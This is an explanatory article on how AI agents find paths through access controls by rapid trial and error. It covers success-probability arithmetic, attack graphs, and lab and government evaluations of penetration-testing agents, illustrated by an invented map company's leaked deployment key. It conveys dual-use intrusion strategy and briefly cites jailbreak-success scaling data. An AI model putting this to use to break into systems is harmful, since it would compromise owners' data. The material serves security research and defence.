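# How AI agents find ways through access controls by rapid trial and error

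## Access controls, and what it means for an agent to search them

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what in a computer system. It includes the password prompt on a website, the list of employees who may change a company's code, and the settings that keep one customer's files separate from another's. Security specialists have long tested these controls by hand, trying one way in after another. Since 2023, researchers have used agents for parts of this work. An agent is a program in which a language model tries a route, reads the result and tries a different one, and it can continue until its computing budget runs out. These searches often find ordinary flaws, such as a weak login, a password left in a file, or a permission set too broadly.

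### Identity, permission and privilege

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines access control in its glossary of security terms as a process of granting or denying specific requests to obtain and use information. The decision usually rests on two separate checks, authentication and authorisation. O'Reilly's *Glossary*, adapted from NIST publications, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation determines what that user, process or device may do. One NIST definition of it is the decision to permit or deny a subject access to an object such as a network, a body of data or an application.

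Marlow Maps is an invented company of nine people that sells printed maps online. Its web application lets customers log in and place orders. Only its three developers can open its code repository, which stores the application's source code and every earlier version of it. Its cloud account, rented from a large provider, holds the servers, the customer database and the backups. A customer authenticates herself by typing her password, and the application then authorises her to see only her own orders.

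A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, and many of the credentials at Marlow Maps belong to programs. The web application presents a key to the database whenever it looks up an order. A deployment program presents a different key to the cloud account whenever a developer releases new code. Each key carries privileges, which are rights to perform particular actions on particular things. NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* lists reading, writing, executing and deleting among its examples. The deployment program has to write to the servers but does not need to read customer backups. The glossary defines *least privilege* as the principle that a system should restrict users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require.

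### Weak logins, exposed secrets and excess permissions

Companies of all sizes break the principle in ordinary work. Suppose a developer at Marlow Maps installs a monitoring dashboard to trace a fault over a weekend, leaves the default password in place, and has forgotten the dashboard by Monday. The security foundation OWASP regularly ranks web application risks, and its *A07:2021* (2021) counts default and well-known passwords as weak authentication, along with a missing second factor, recovery questions such as a mother's maiden name, and logins that let a program guess repeatedly.

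An exposed secret is a credential left where someone not entitled to it can read it. For example, a developer whose test fails because the program cannot reach the database might paste the database key into the code and save the file to the repository. Even if she deletes the line the next morning, the repository still holds the earlier version, and the key works until somebody replaces it. Keys get into log files and chat messages in much the same way, when someone in a hurry has to give a program a key.

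Misconfigured permissions grant more access than the owner intended. For example, a deployment program might stop with a permission error the night before a sale. Finding the missing permission could take an hour, so someone makes the program an administrator of the whole cloud account, which takes a minute. The release goes through, and nothing reminds anyone of the change afterwards, because excess permissions don't cause errors that stop work and prompt complaints, as missing ones do.

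OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on data for more than 2.8 million applications. Broken access control, meaning a failure to enforce what users may do, ranks first. On average, 3.73% of the applications tested had a flaw of that type. Misconfiguration rose from fifth place in 2021 to second, at 3.00%. OWASP finds this unsurprising because applications' behaviour increasingly depends on their settings. Authentication failures rank seventh, and standard login frameworks seem to be reducing them. Exposed secrets have no category of their own. OWASP warns that its data mostly reflect what testers can check automatically, so the percentages are probably low.

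The weaknesses matter more in combination. Suppose the forgotten dashboard at Marlow Maps displays log lines, one of which contains the deployment key, and the key now belongs to an administrator. Someone who guesses the manufacturer's password can then find the key and use it to reach the customer backups. A sequence of steps like this, from the access someone has to access they were not meant to have, is a privileged path. No step in this one requires a software flaw, because the dashboard accepted a valid password and the cloud account accepted a valid key. To find the path, a searcher has to look at what each new piece of access reveals and work out where it could lead.

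### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this kind of search runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's task. The model then produces either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

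Suppose an agent inside the Marlow Maps network requests a list of backups from the cloud account and receives a refusal that names the permission it lacks. The refusal goes into the model's prompt like any other result, and the model can use it to narrow the search, for example by looking next for an account that has that permission.

Models read and write text in tokens, units that often correspond to a word or part of one, and providers charge by the number of tokens processed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, points out that a model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to send the entire history each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the nth call sends 1,000 × n tokens, and a run of N steps sends 1,000 × N(N + 1)/2 in total. One run of 100 steps therefore sends about 5 million tokens, while ten separate runs of ten steps send only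 550,000 altogether. The real difference in cost is smaller because providers store and reuse the computation for text they have just processed. According to Bolin, this makes the cost of running the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The context window also limits how many tokens one call can take. As the history approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter summary.

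The blank slate also makes agents easy to copy. Two running agents with the same model and tools differ only in the text of their prompts and the state of the machines they work on, so an operator can add another searcher by starting the program again and paying for more tokens. Willison estimates that a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes far more work. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, ran a system of this kind, ARTEMIS, on a university network with the university's consent. A supervising agent started sub-agents, with up to eight running at once and an average of 2.82. One configuration cost about $18 an hour and another $59, compared with roughly $60 for a professional. Such a search is limited by its search budget, which is the number of attempts, tokens or hours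 the operator allows. Each further attempt adds some chance of success.

### Two meanings of brute force

Brute force in security traditionally means trying every password. A script generates the candidates or takes them from a list, submits them in turn and only has to check whether each one works. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, and each additional letter multiplies the number by 26. Programs have done this for decades, and a language model would be a poor replacement because it would spend many tokens on a guess that a script makes in a tiny fraction of a second. The usual defences are longer passwords and locking the account after a few wrong guesses.

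Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, uses the phrase "brute force" differently. He calls coding agents brute force tools for finding solutions, and thinks they suit problems that have a clear criterion for success and take tedious trial and error to solve. His examples are harmless, such as finding out why a test fails or speeding up a slow database query. In an earlier note, from July 2025, he contrasted this approach with working through the same problem by hand.

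Getting past an access control is a search in which success is often easy to recognise and many failures provide information. The possible steps are of different kinds, such as reading the documentation, looking through old versions of a file, or checking what an account is allowed to do. A script written in advance can run any of these steps, but choosing the next one used to require a person to interpret the last result, so the search could go only as fast as that person could read. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes agents that interpret the output of their tools and adapt their strategy over several phases of an attack without human intervention.

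From here on, brute-force search means trying many different routes until one works. Guessing passwords is one such route. An account lock defends against only some of them. It counts wrong passwords at one login, so an agent that tries each login once, or finds a working key in a file, never triggers it.

Willison also describes how users make such searches more likely on ordinary office machines by switching off command approvals. Coding agents by default ask a person to approve almost every command, and he thinks this greatly reduces their power to solve problems by brute force, which tempts users to turn the approvals off. In one experiment, he applied least privilege by giving the agent a key that worked only inside a separate cloud organisation with a $5 spending limit, though this took some deliberate setup.

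### Scanner, tester and agent

Organisations already had two ways to look for weak points in their systems before AI agents. They could run a vulnerability scanner, which is a program that performs a fixed set of checks, or authorise a specialist called a penetration tester to attack the system.

| | What it can interpret | How fast it works | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Responses that match rules written in advance | Automated checks, at machine speed | At the end of its checks |
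| Human tester | Text, screens and context, including oddities no rule covers | A few leads at a time, in working hours | When the paid time runs out or the leads look dead |
| Agent | Most text, including errors and documentation, with some misreadings | Several leads in parallel, at any hour | When the model issues a final message or the budget runs out |

Security scanners depend on a person to read their results. *Agentic Security* (2026) notes that they were designed for someone at a graphical console. Some older tools combined scanner results with a map of the network to plot likely attack paths, but *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) classes even these as rule-based and dependent on human supervision. The university in the study by Lin and colleagues scanned its network every month, yet ten professionals, each asked for at least ten hours of work, found 49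 distinct vulnerabilities there. Each professional found at least one that gave system or administrator-level access. The scanner may already have flagged some of the 49 that were still awaiting repair, so it did not necessarily miss them all.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how human testers look broadly first, then pursue the promising paths in depth, continually deciding what to drop. They rely on experience to judge how hard a path will be, and they can follow only a limited number at once. One professional in the university test noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it, whereas ARTEMIS started a sub-agent as soon as a scan found something of interest.

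ARTEMIS was less reliable at interpreting the results. It reported successful logins with default passwords because the web server had returned its standard success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page after a failed attempt. Anyone looking at the screen would have seen that. Working in text helped in another case, where ARTEMIS used the command line to get into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers rejected its encryption.

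Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and another agent, CyAgent, after just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours by summarising its progress and clearing its context between sessions. Lin and colleagues ran each of the three with GPT-5 in at least one configuration, so how long an agent keeps working evidently depends a good deal on the software around the model.

An agent can also keep searching in the wrong place. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which reflects models of mid to late 2025, describes a case in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding how an intruder had entered a system. A human investigator searched more widely and found a management page with a default password in about five minutes. The companies summarize the difference as "AI iterates; humans pivot." However, the agent was at a disadvantage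 because it started with three directories from an earlier, narrower search, and it stayed within them.

Deng and colleagues found related faults in 200 failed runs by five systems. In 16% of the runs the agent committed too early to one path, and in 18% it lost track of something it had found, such as a credential. Adding an estimate of each path's difficulty cut the rate of planning and memory failures from 58% to 27%, so at least part of the problem is the agents' design. Models have also improved. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

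A thorough search can make up for a good deal of missing judgement. PentesterLab (2026) recounts a test by Eddie Zhang on an unpublished flaw in a network-management program. A rule-based scanner missed the flaw, as did an autonomous agent that ran for almost 12 hours and used 60 million tokens. A much simpler program, which used a model on local hardware to review the code file by file, found it every time, after reading 120 million tokens. This is a second-hand account of a single flaw, but almost every model Zhang tried recognised the problem once the review reached the right file.

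## The arithmetic of many attempts

The program in Zhang's test found the flaw because it could afford to read every file. An agent looking for a way past access controls gains from persistence in a similar way. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting in, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

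1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, 100 give about 63%, and 500 give about 99%. The figure for 100 attempts is below 100% because some series of 100 contain two or three successes and others contain none.

A person who needed an hour per attempt would take more than twelve working weeks to make 500 attempts. An agent that needed two minutes per attempt would take about 17 hours. At $18 an hour, the running cost of the cheaper ARTEMIS configuration, those 500 attempts would cost about $300. Security designers call the effort an attacker needs to defeat a protection its work factor, and cheap attempts lower it even when the protection stays the same.

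Repetition only helps if the agent can tell when it has succeeded. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a small model answered mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. It produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. But when the researchers used standard methods to pick one final answer, such as taking the most common one, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. An agent trying to get past an access control can usually tell whether an attempt worked, although ARTEMIS's false reports of successful logins show that it can still misread the result.

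### Why the formula overstates

Brown and colleagues use *coverage* to mean the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. They measured it on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, using the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. Each attempt was a complete run in which the model read and edited code with tools, and the runs did not share results. Coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, well above the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result from any system.

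That is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula gives. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, 20 attempts would have fixed 97% of the faults and 250 practically all of them. The gap is wider for Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, on competitive programming problems. Its coverage rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, while the formula gives 86%.

The error comes from applying an average to every problem. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of breaking into one company and no chance of breaking into another, because the second has no path for an intruder to find. The average chance per attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each company, the average chance of a break-in is 43%, not the 63% that a 1% chance at both companies would give. More attempts can't raise it above 50%.

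The chance of success also depends on whether this particular agent can find the path. If a model's habits lead it away from the forgotten dashboard at Marlow Maps, most reruns with the same prompt will miss it too. Repeated attempts by one model are therefore correlated. Each failure suggests that p is lower for this target than the average indicated, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the first one seemed to be.

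### From a spread of chances to a power law

Real targets have more than two levels of difficulty. A common way to describe the spread is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and gives each value of p between 0 and 1 the density

f(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. When a is below 1, many targets have p close to 0. A larger b makes high values of p rarer.

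A target with chance p survives k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. To get the average over all targets, multiply this by the density and integrate. The extra factor merges with the (1 − p) already there and turns b into b + k, so

average failure = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = Γ(a + b) Γ(b + k) / [Γ(b) Γ(a + b + k)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large k, the ratio Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k) approaches k^(−a). Average failure therefore falls roughly as a power law, a constant times k^(−a).

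For a single target with p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve the chance that all attempts have failed. The power law for a mixture falls more slowly. With a = 0.3, the total number of attempts must grow about tenfold for each halving of the average chance that all have failed. The table compares the cases, using b = 29.7 for the mixture so that its average chance of success per attempt is also 1%.

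| Attempts on each system | Success if every system has p = 1% | Success on a mixture averaging 1% | Success on the mixture if 30% of systems have no path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 36% | 25% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 58% | 41% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 83% | 58% |

Early attempts get through the easy systems, so the ones left are harder. In the mixture, the next attempt on a system that has withstood 100 attempts has an average chance of success of only 0.23%, and after 500 attempts the chance is 0.06%. Anyone who can choose among targets would do better to move to an untried system than to keep trying one that has withstood many attempts.

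In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) traced the observed curves to this kind of mixture. They used Brown and colleagues' data on 128 mathematics problems and another team's data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. The failure rate on each individual problem fell exponentially, as the simple formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average across problems. They also proved that a power law with a given exponent requires a matching concentration of problems near p = 0, regardless of the rest of the distribution.

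The fitted exponents ran from 0.19 to 0.37 on the mathematics problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 for jailbreaking. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. Every harmful request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no group of very hard cases to slow the curve, and the success rate climbed much faster. Attacks on a company whose systems all have some easy way in would presumably follow a curve more like that one. The exponents come from other kinds of task, so their values should not be applied to access controls.

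Correlation between attempts is another possible cause. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a similar curve from it without assuming a mixture of easy and difficult problems. An agent could make its attempts less correlated by varying its approach, but that wouldn't help against a target with no path in. The overall success curve doesn't show which cause produced it.

Extending such a curve from a short test is also unsafe. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that fitting a straight power law to a few attempts can capture a term that dominates early and then fades. Their alternative fits a Beta distribution to the counts of successes and failures on each problem, and it tracked the results of 10,000 real attempts far better than earlier methods. They also recommend spending more of the test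 budget on the hardest problems, because those determine the results when the number of attempts is large.

A test that finds no way into a system may have used too few runs. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of getting in on each run. A test of 100 runs will miss the weakness about 61% of the time, but an intruder who makes 1,000 runs has a 99.3% chance of finding it.

### Whether another model helps

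The evidence suggests that running a different model helps less against a shared blind spot than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and found that those that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

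A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the 90.5% of the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. That last figure is of little use to someone who has to settle on one legal answer, because they can't tell which model is correct. But if 15 models propose 15 places to look for a key, an intruding agent can try them all, and the system will show which one works. Variety is therefore more useful in a search with a clear test of success than the poor result of the vote suggests, even though the models overlap a good deal.

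### Five steps, and the value of keeping progress

Most intrusions take more than one step. Suppose a path has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success. An agent that must get all five right in one pass succeeds with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 passes. Even if it abandons each pass at the first failure, it tries an average of about 111,000 steps before it gets through.

Now suppose the agent can retry a failed step without losing its earlier progress. Each step is as hard as before and takes ten tries on average, so the whole path takes an average of 50. With 50 tries, the agent finishes about 57% of the time, and with 100 tries, about 98% of the time.

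The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the same effect in *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), using a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Blindly trying full combinations takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, someone can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 tries.

The searcher learns from the click that a dial is set correctly, and that dial stays in place while the next one turns. Both are needed. The clicks would help much less if every mistake reset all the dials, and without clicks the searcher wouldn't know which dials were right. Simon illustrates the effect of losing progress with two watchmakers who assemble watches of 1,000 parts and must sometimes stop to answer the telephone. One builds stable units of ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls to pieces at every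 interruption. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimates that the second watchmaker takes about four thousand times as long.

Computer systems give an agent plenty of feedback and let it keep the progress it has made. A refusal that names the missing permission narrows what the agent has to try next, and a working credential usually still works the next day. Once the agent at Marlow Maps has found the deployment key, it doesn't have to guess the dashboard password again each time it tries something new in the cloud account.

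A defender can undo some of this progress. If each failed try at the five steps carries a 10% chance that someone notices and cancels all the access gained so far, the average rises from 50 tries to about 264. With a 50% chance, it rises to about 11,200. These figures assume that the intruder can start again through the same entry point, which a defender who has noticed the intrusion is unlikely to leave open.

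For these reasons, the simple formula doesn't apply to this kind of search. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, such as repairing code in response to error messages. Brown and colleagues also kept every attempt separate, and named feedback and learning from previous attempts as ways to improve on their results. The formula overestimates the chance of success when each attempt starts fresh against a mixture of targets, and can greatly underestimate it when an agent learns as it goes.

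### What a more capable model changes

According to Simon, problem-solving is trial and error made selective by the results of paths already tried and by experience of similar problems. A language model gets a good deal of such experience from training on many configuration files and accounts of past mistakes, so a more capable model can make a better first guess about where a busy developer might have left a key. Raising the chance per attempt from 1% to 3% cuts the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of success from 230 to 76.

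A better ability to interpret errors helps in the middle of a path, where a weaker model may mistake an informative refusal for a dead end. How much it helps depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If a better model doubles the chance of success at each of the five steps from 10% to 20%, passing all five without a failure becomes 32 times as likely, at one in 3,125. If the agent can retry each step and keep its progress, the average number of tries only halves, from 50 to 25. Skill therefore matters most where a mistake has serious consequences, such as raising an alarm, because otherwise a mediocre agent loses only some time and tokens.

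An agent also needs fewer tries if it remembers where it has looked. Suppose 100 places might hold a key and only one does. An agent that picks at random and forgets what it has checked has a 63% chance of finding the key in 100 tries, while one that never repeats a place is certain to find it and needs about 50 tries on average. Forgetting is a weakness in current designs. Deng and colleagues found that agents lost track of credentials they had already discovered.

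The biggest change comes when a model considers a kind of route that another never would, because p then rises from zero. Brown and colleagues ran the Pythia models, an older family, up to 10,000 times on each competitive programming problem, and no attempt succeeded. They suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. A tiny Pythia model did better on mathematics, solving 0.27% of problems with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000.

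If a weaker model has some chance of solving a problem, repeated attempts can cheaply make up for its lack of skill. On the software faults, five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while a single attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, solved 26.7% for $51. The prices and models are from 2024, but repetition can still make up for less skill. Which model does better for the same amount of computation depends on the task. The smaller of two Llama models always did better on the mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming.

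Researchers disagree somewhat about how a better model changes the curve. Brown and colleagues observed that curves within a model family have much the same shape, and that a stronger model reaches each level with several times fewer attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted power laws in which the exponent for the Pythia family on mathematics rises steadily with size, from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. This suggests that larger models also gain more from each additional attempt.

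*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) suggests that such gains have a limit. It analyses a linear model, which is much simpler than a language model, and finds that once the model's systematic errors are gone, the exponent depends only on how many very hard cases there are. Better training can remove a model's systematic errors, but it can't help an agent find a way through access controls if none exists.

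### Attack graphs

The number of paths through a system depends on how its weaknesses connect. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define an attack graph as a compact representation of every path through a system that lets an intruder reach their goal. Each point is a state of the system, including what the intruder can access so far, and each arrow is a step that changes that state. At Marlow Maps, one arrow leads from the open internet to the dashboard, another from the dashboard's log to the deployment key, and a third from the key to the backups.

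Specialists used to draw these graphs by hand, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred points. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a paper reproduced in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004). Their program takes a description of the network and a rule, such as "no intruder ever controls the database machine", and finds every sequence of known attacks that breaks it. Their first example had two machines behind a firewall, four types of attack and 101 reachable states, and the program took about five seconds. After they added two machines, four types of attack and several more weaknesses, there were 6,190 reachable states, and the program took two hours to build a graph with 68,364 arrows.

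An intruder needs only one of these paths, so the defender has to close them all. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the defender. If a company has 500 permission settings and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is over 99%. Not every mistake opens a path to something valuable, but an agent can check a great many to see which ones do.

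A defender can cut every path without removing every weakness. The researchers call a set of attacks *critical* if blocking them leaves the intruder no way to the goal. In their small example, the intruder needed three of the four types of attack, so blocking any one of those three would have closed every path. Likewise, taking administrator rights away from the deployment key at Marlow Maps would close every path to the backups that relies on those rights, including paths nobody has thought of yet.

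Finding the smallest critical set is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Defenders can accept a set that may not be the smallest, and Jha and colleagues give a method with a proven limit on how much larger that set can be. A more serious difficulty is that the graph includes only the machines, connections and attacks that someone has described to the program. A forgotten dashboard will not be in the graph, but an agent exploring the network may find it.

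Defenders can also leave a path open and watch it. The team assigned each attack in their example an arbitrary chance of detection and calculated that an intruder using the best strategy would reach the database machine unnoticed 20% of the time. The network had no monitoring between its two internal machines. Adding a monitor there cut the figure to 2.5%, while adding one on the database machine cut it only to 16%.

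Detection limits an intruder's overall chance of success because it can stop further attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the intruder shut out for good, the intruder eventually succeeds about half the time, however many attempts the budget allows. If the chance of being shut out is 10%, that drops to about 9%. A protection that only slows the intruder down doesn't limit the chance of eventual success in this way.

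### What repetition cannot reach

Some barriers hold against any feasible number of guesses. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine trying a trillion keys every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. A million such machines would still need about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. By contrast, a single machine could try every password of eight lower-case letters in about a fifth of a second at the same rate.

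With a sound encryption method, a guess at the key that is wrong in one bit fails just as completely as one that is wrong in every bit, so an agent can't work out the key bit by bit. A more capable model is no better at guessing, because a truly random key has no pattern it could have learned.

A key protects a system only as long as an intruder has to guess it. A program that uses the key needs a copy of it, and if a copy is exposed in a repository of 2,000 files, an agent can find it by reading at most 2,000 files. The agent therefore has no reason to guess the key and looks for a place where somebody has left it.

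## Laboratory tests with planted weaknesses

To test whether an agent can find an exposed key, a researcher can leave one on a test machine and start the agent. The researcher knows that a path to the key exists and where it runs, so a failed run counts against the agent. On a real network, the same failure might only mean that there was nothing to find. These experiments range from single machines with one mistake on each to simulated company networks that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over.

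### One machine, one mistake

Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, tested six models on 12 Linux virtual machines, each with one planted weakness. The agent starts logged in to an ordinary user account and has to become root, the administrator who may do anything on the machine. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than one started with.

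The weaknesses are everyday mistakes. On three machines, the user can misuse a program that runs with administrator rights. On a fourth, the user belongs to a group whose members can in effect act as administrator. On three others, the password for root, the administrator account, is poorly protected: it is the same as the user's, it is "root", or it is stored in a text file in the user's own folder. Three more machines expose a secret, for example in a configuration file or the command history. On the last two, the user can tamper with scheduled jobs that run as administrator.

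The agent had at most 40 rounds, each consisting of a command and its output. The researchers ran every configuration three times and counted a machine as solved if at least one run succeeded. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of solving a machine on each run, the machine will count as solved about 70% of the time. This scoring is useful for estimating what an intruder who can easily retry could do, but it overstates what a single run achieves.

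GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved five machines. Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download, solved two. The other four models, three of them small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, solved one each. The researchers then gave the agents a one-line hint about which part of the system to examine, similar to the output of an automated checking tool. They also tried several additions to the software around the model, such as having the model analyse each output before choosing the next command. The table groups the results by type of weakness.

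| Planted weakness | Human tester, no hint | GPT-4o, no hint | GPT-4o, hint | Llama 3.1 8B, hint and additions | Llama 3.1 70B, hint and additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with excess rights | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Privileged group | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Poor passwords | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Exposed secrets | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
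| Scheduled jobs | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| All | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Without a hint, no model solved any of the machines with exposed secrets, although the human tester solved all three. Probst and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty was discovering a weakness rather than exploiting it. Discovery includes recognising a weakness in output the agent already has. On one machine, every model listed the vulnerable program in its output and then spent its time on others that were no use.

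Without a hint, the human tester couldn't get into two of the password machines, one where root had the same password as the user and one where root's password was "root". With a hint, the tester needed only one or two steps. Two of the small models got into the first machine unaided within seven rounds. Trying such a guess takes an agent almost no effort, even when a specialist might not think it worth making.

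The small models spent most of a run repeating a few commands, so they made fewer than 40 different attempts in 40 rounds. The most useful single addition was the short analysis after each output. With this analysis and the hint, Llama 3.1 8B solved six machines instead of two. With its best combination of additions it solved eight, though it solved three of those in only one run out of three. In one case, it identified the right flaw but refused to exploit it, because it misread a hint about "bad" programs as a warning not to trust them.

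Happe and Cito published the 12 machines in 2024. In their earlier tests with Kaplan, GPT-4 Turbo solved 33% of them without hints and 67% with hints. Llama 3 8B solved none without hints and 17% with them, and the human tester solved 75% and 91%. The introduction to the 2026 paper also gives a figure of about 80% for cloud models but doesn't state the conditions. All the models in both rounds are now old, and each machine accounts for about eight percentage points of a score. The researchers expect newer models to score differently but think discovery will remain the harder part.

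### What a larger budget buys

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular allowed much longer searches. Most of their tasks were self-contained challenges in which an agent had to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular.

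Older models gained somewhat from the extra budget, but recent ones gained more and could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so those tasks would have seemed beyond the models' ability in a test that stopped at 10 million.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at roughly 5.4 points each. On that trend, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

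The costs are still small for an intruder. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 for the easier challenges to about $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed. Later it rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. An average across tasks can hide this pattern. In AISI's illustration, if every run used its full allowance, the short runs would take 40 million tokens per success and the long ones 167 million. The short runs use fewer tokens per success on average, but they may never solve the task that matters to the person paying.

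The number of tokens an agent needs also depends on how long the work would take a person. AISI's *More compute, more capability* examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from the research organisation METR. The tokens needed grew as a power of human task time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute's task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task millions and a week's work billions. Those steps are steeper than the fitted exponent implies, so they are at best a rough guide.

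A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete tasks 80% of the time if the work would take a human about two hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks of about 14 hours.

Newer models make better use of such a budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined how ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 performed on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks. The later models solved tasks that earlier ones never did, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer output tokens. However, across its test suites, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10–30% of tasks.

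Published scores are hard to compare for the same reason. According to *CT0* (2026), OpenAI's reports on its GPT-5 series estimate the chance that at least one of 12 attempts at a cyber task succeeds. This is a reasonable upper estimate of risk, but it can't be compared with the result of a single attempt on a fixed budget.

### Checking the work, and diminishing returns

According to AISI, extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. It helps little where feedback is weak. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, for example, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

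McFadyen and colleagues directly tested how much feedback helps agents on tasks outside security. Agents could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs the software reported whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions that agents had to answer without tools, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where agents could run code, the gains were much closer, at 16.0 and 12.7 points, possibly because agents with tools can already find out a good deal for themselves.

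AISI's cyber tests gave more feedback than an access control does on its own, because the software also notified the agent when it had completed the task. An intruder looking for a company's most valuable data gets no such notification.

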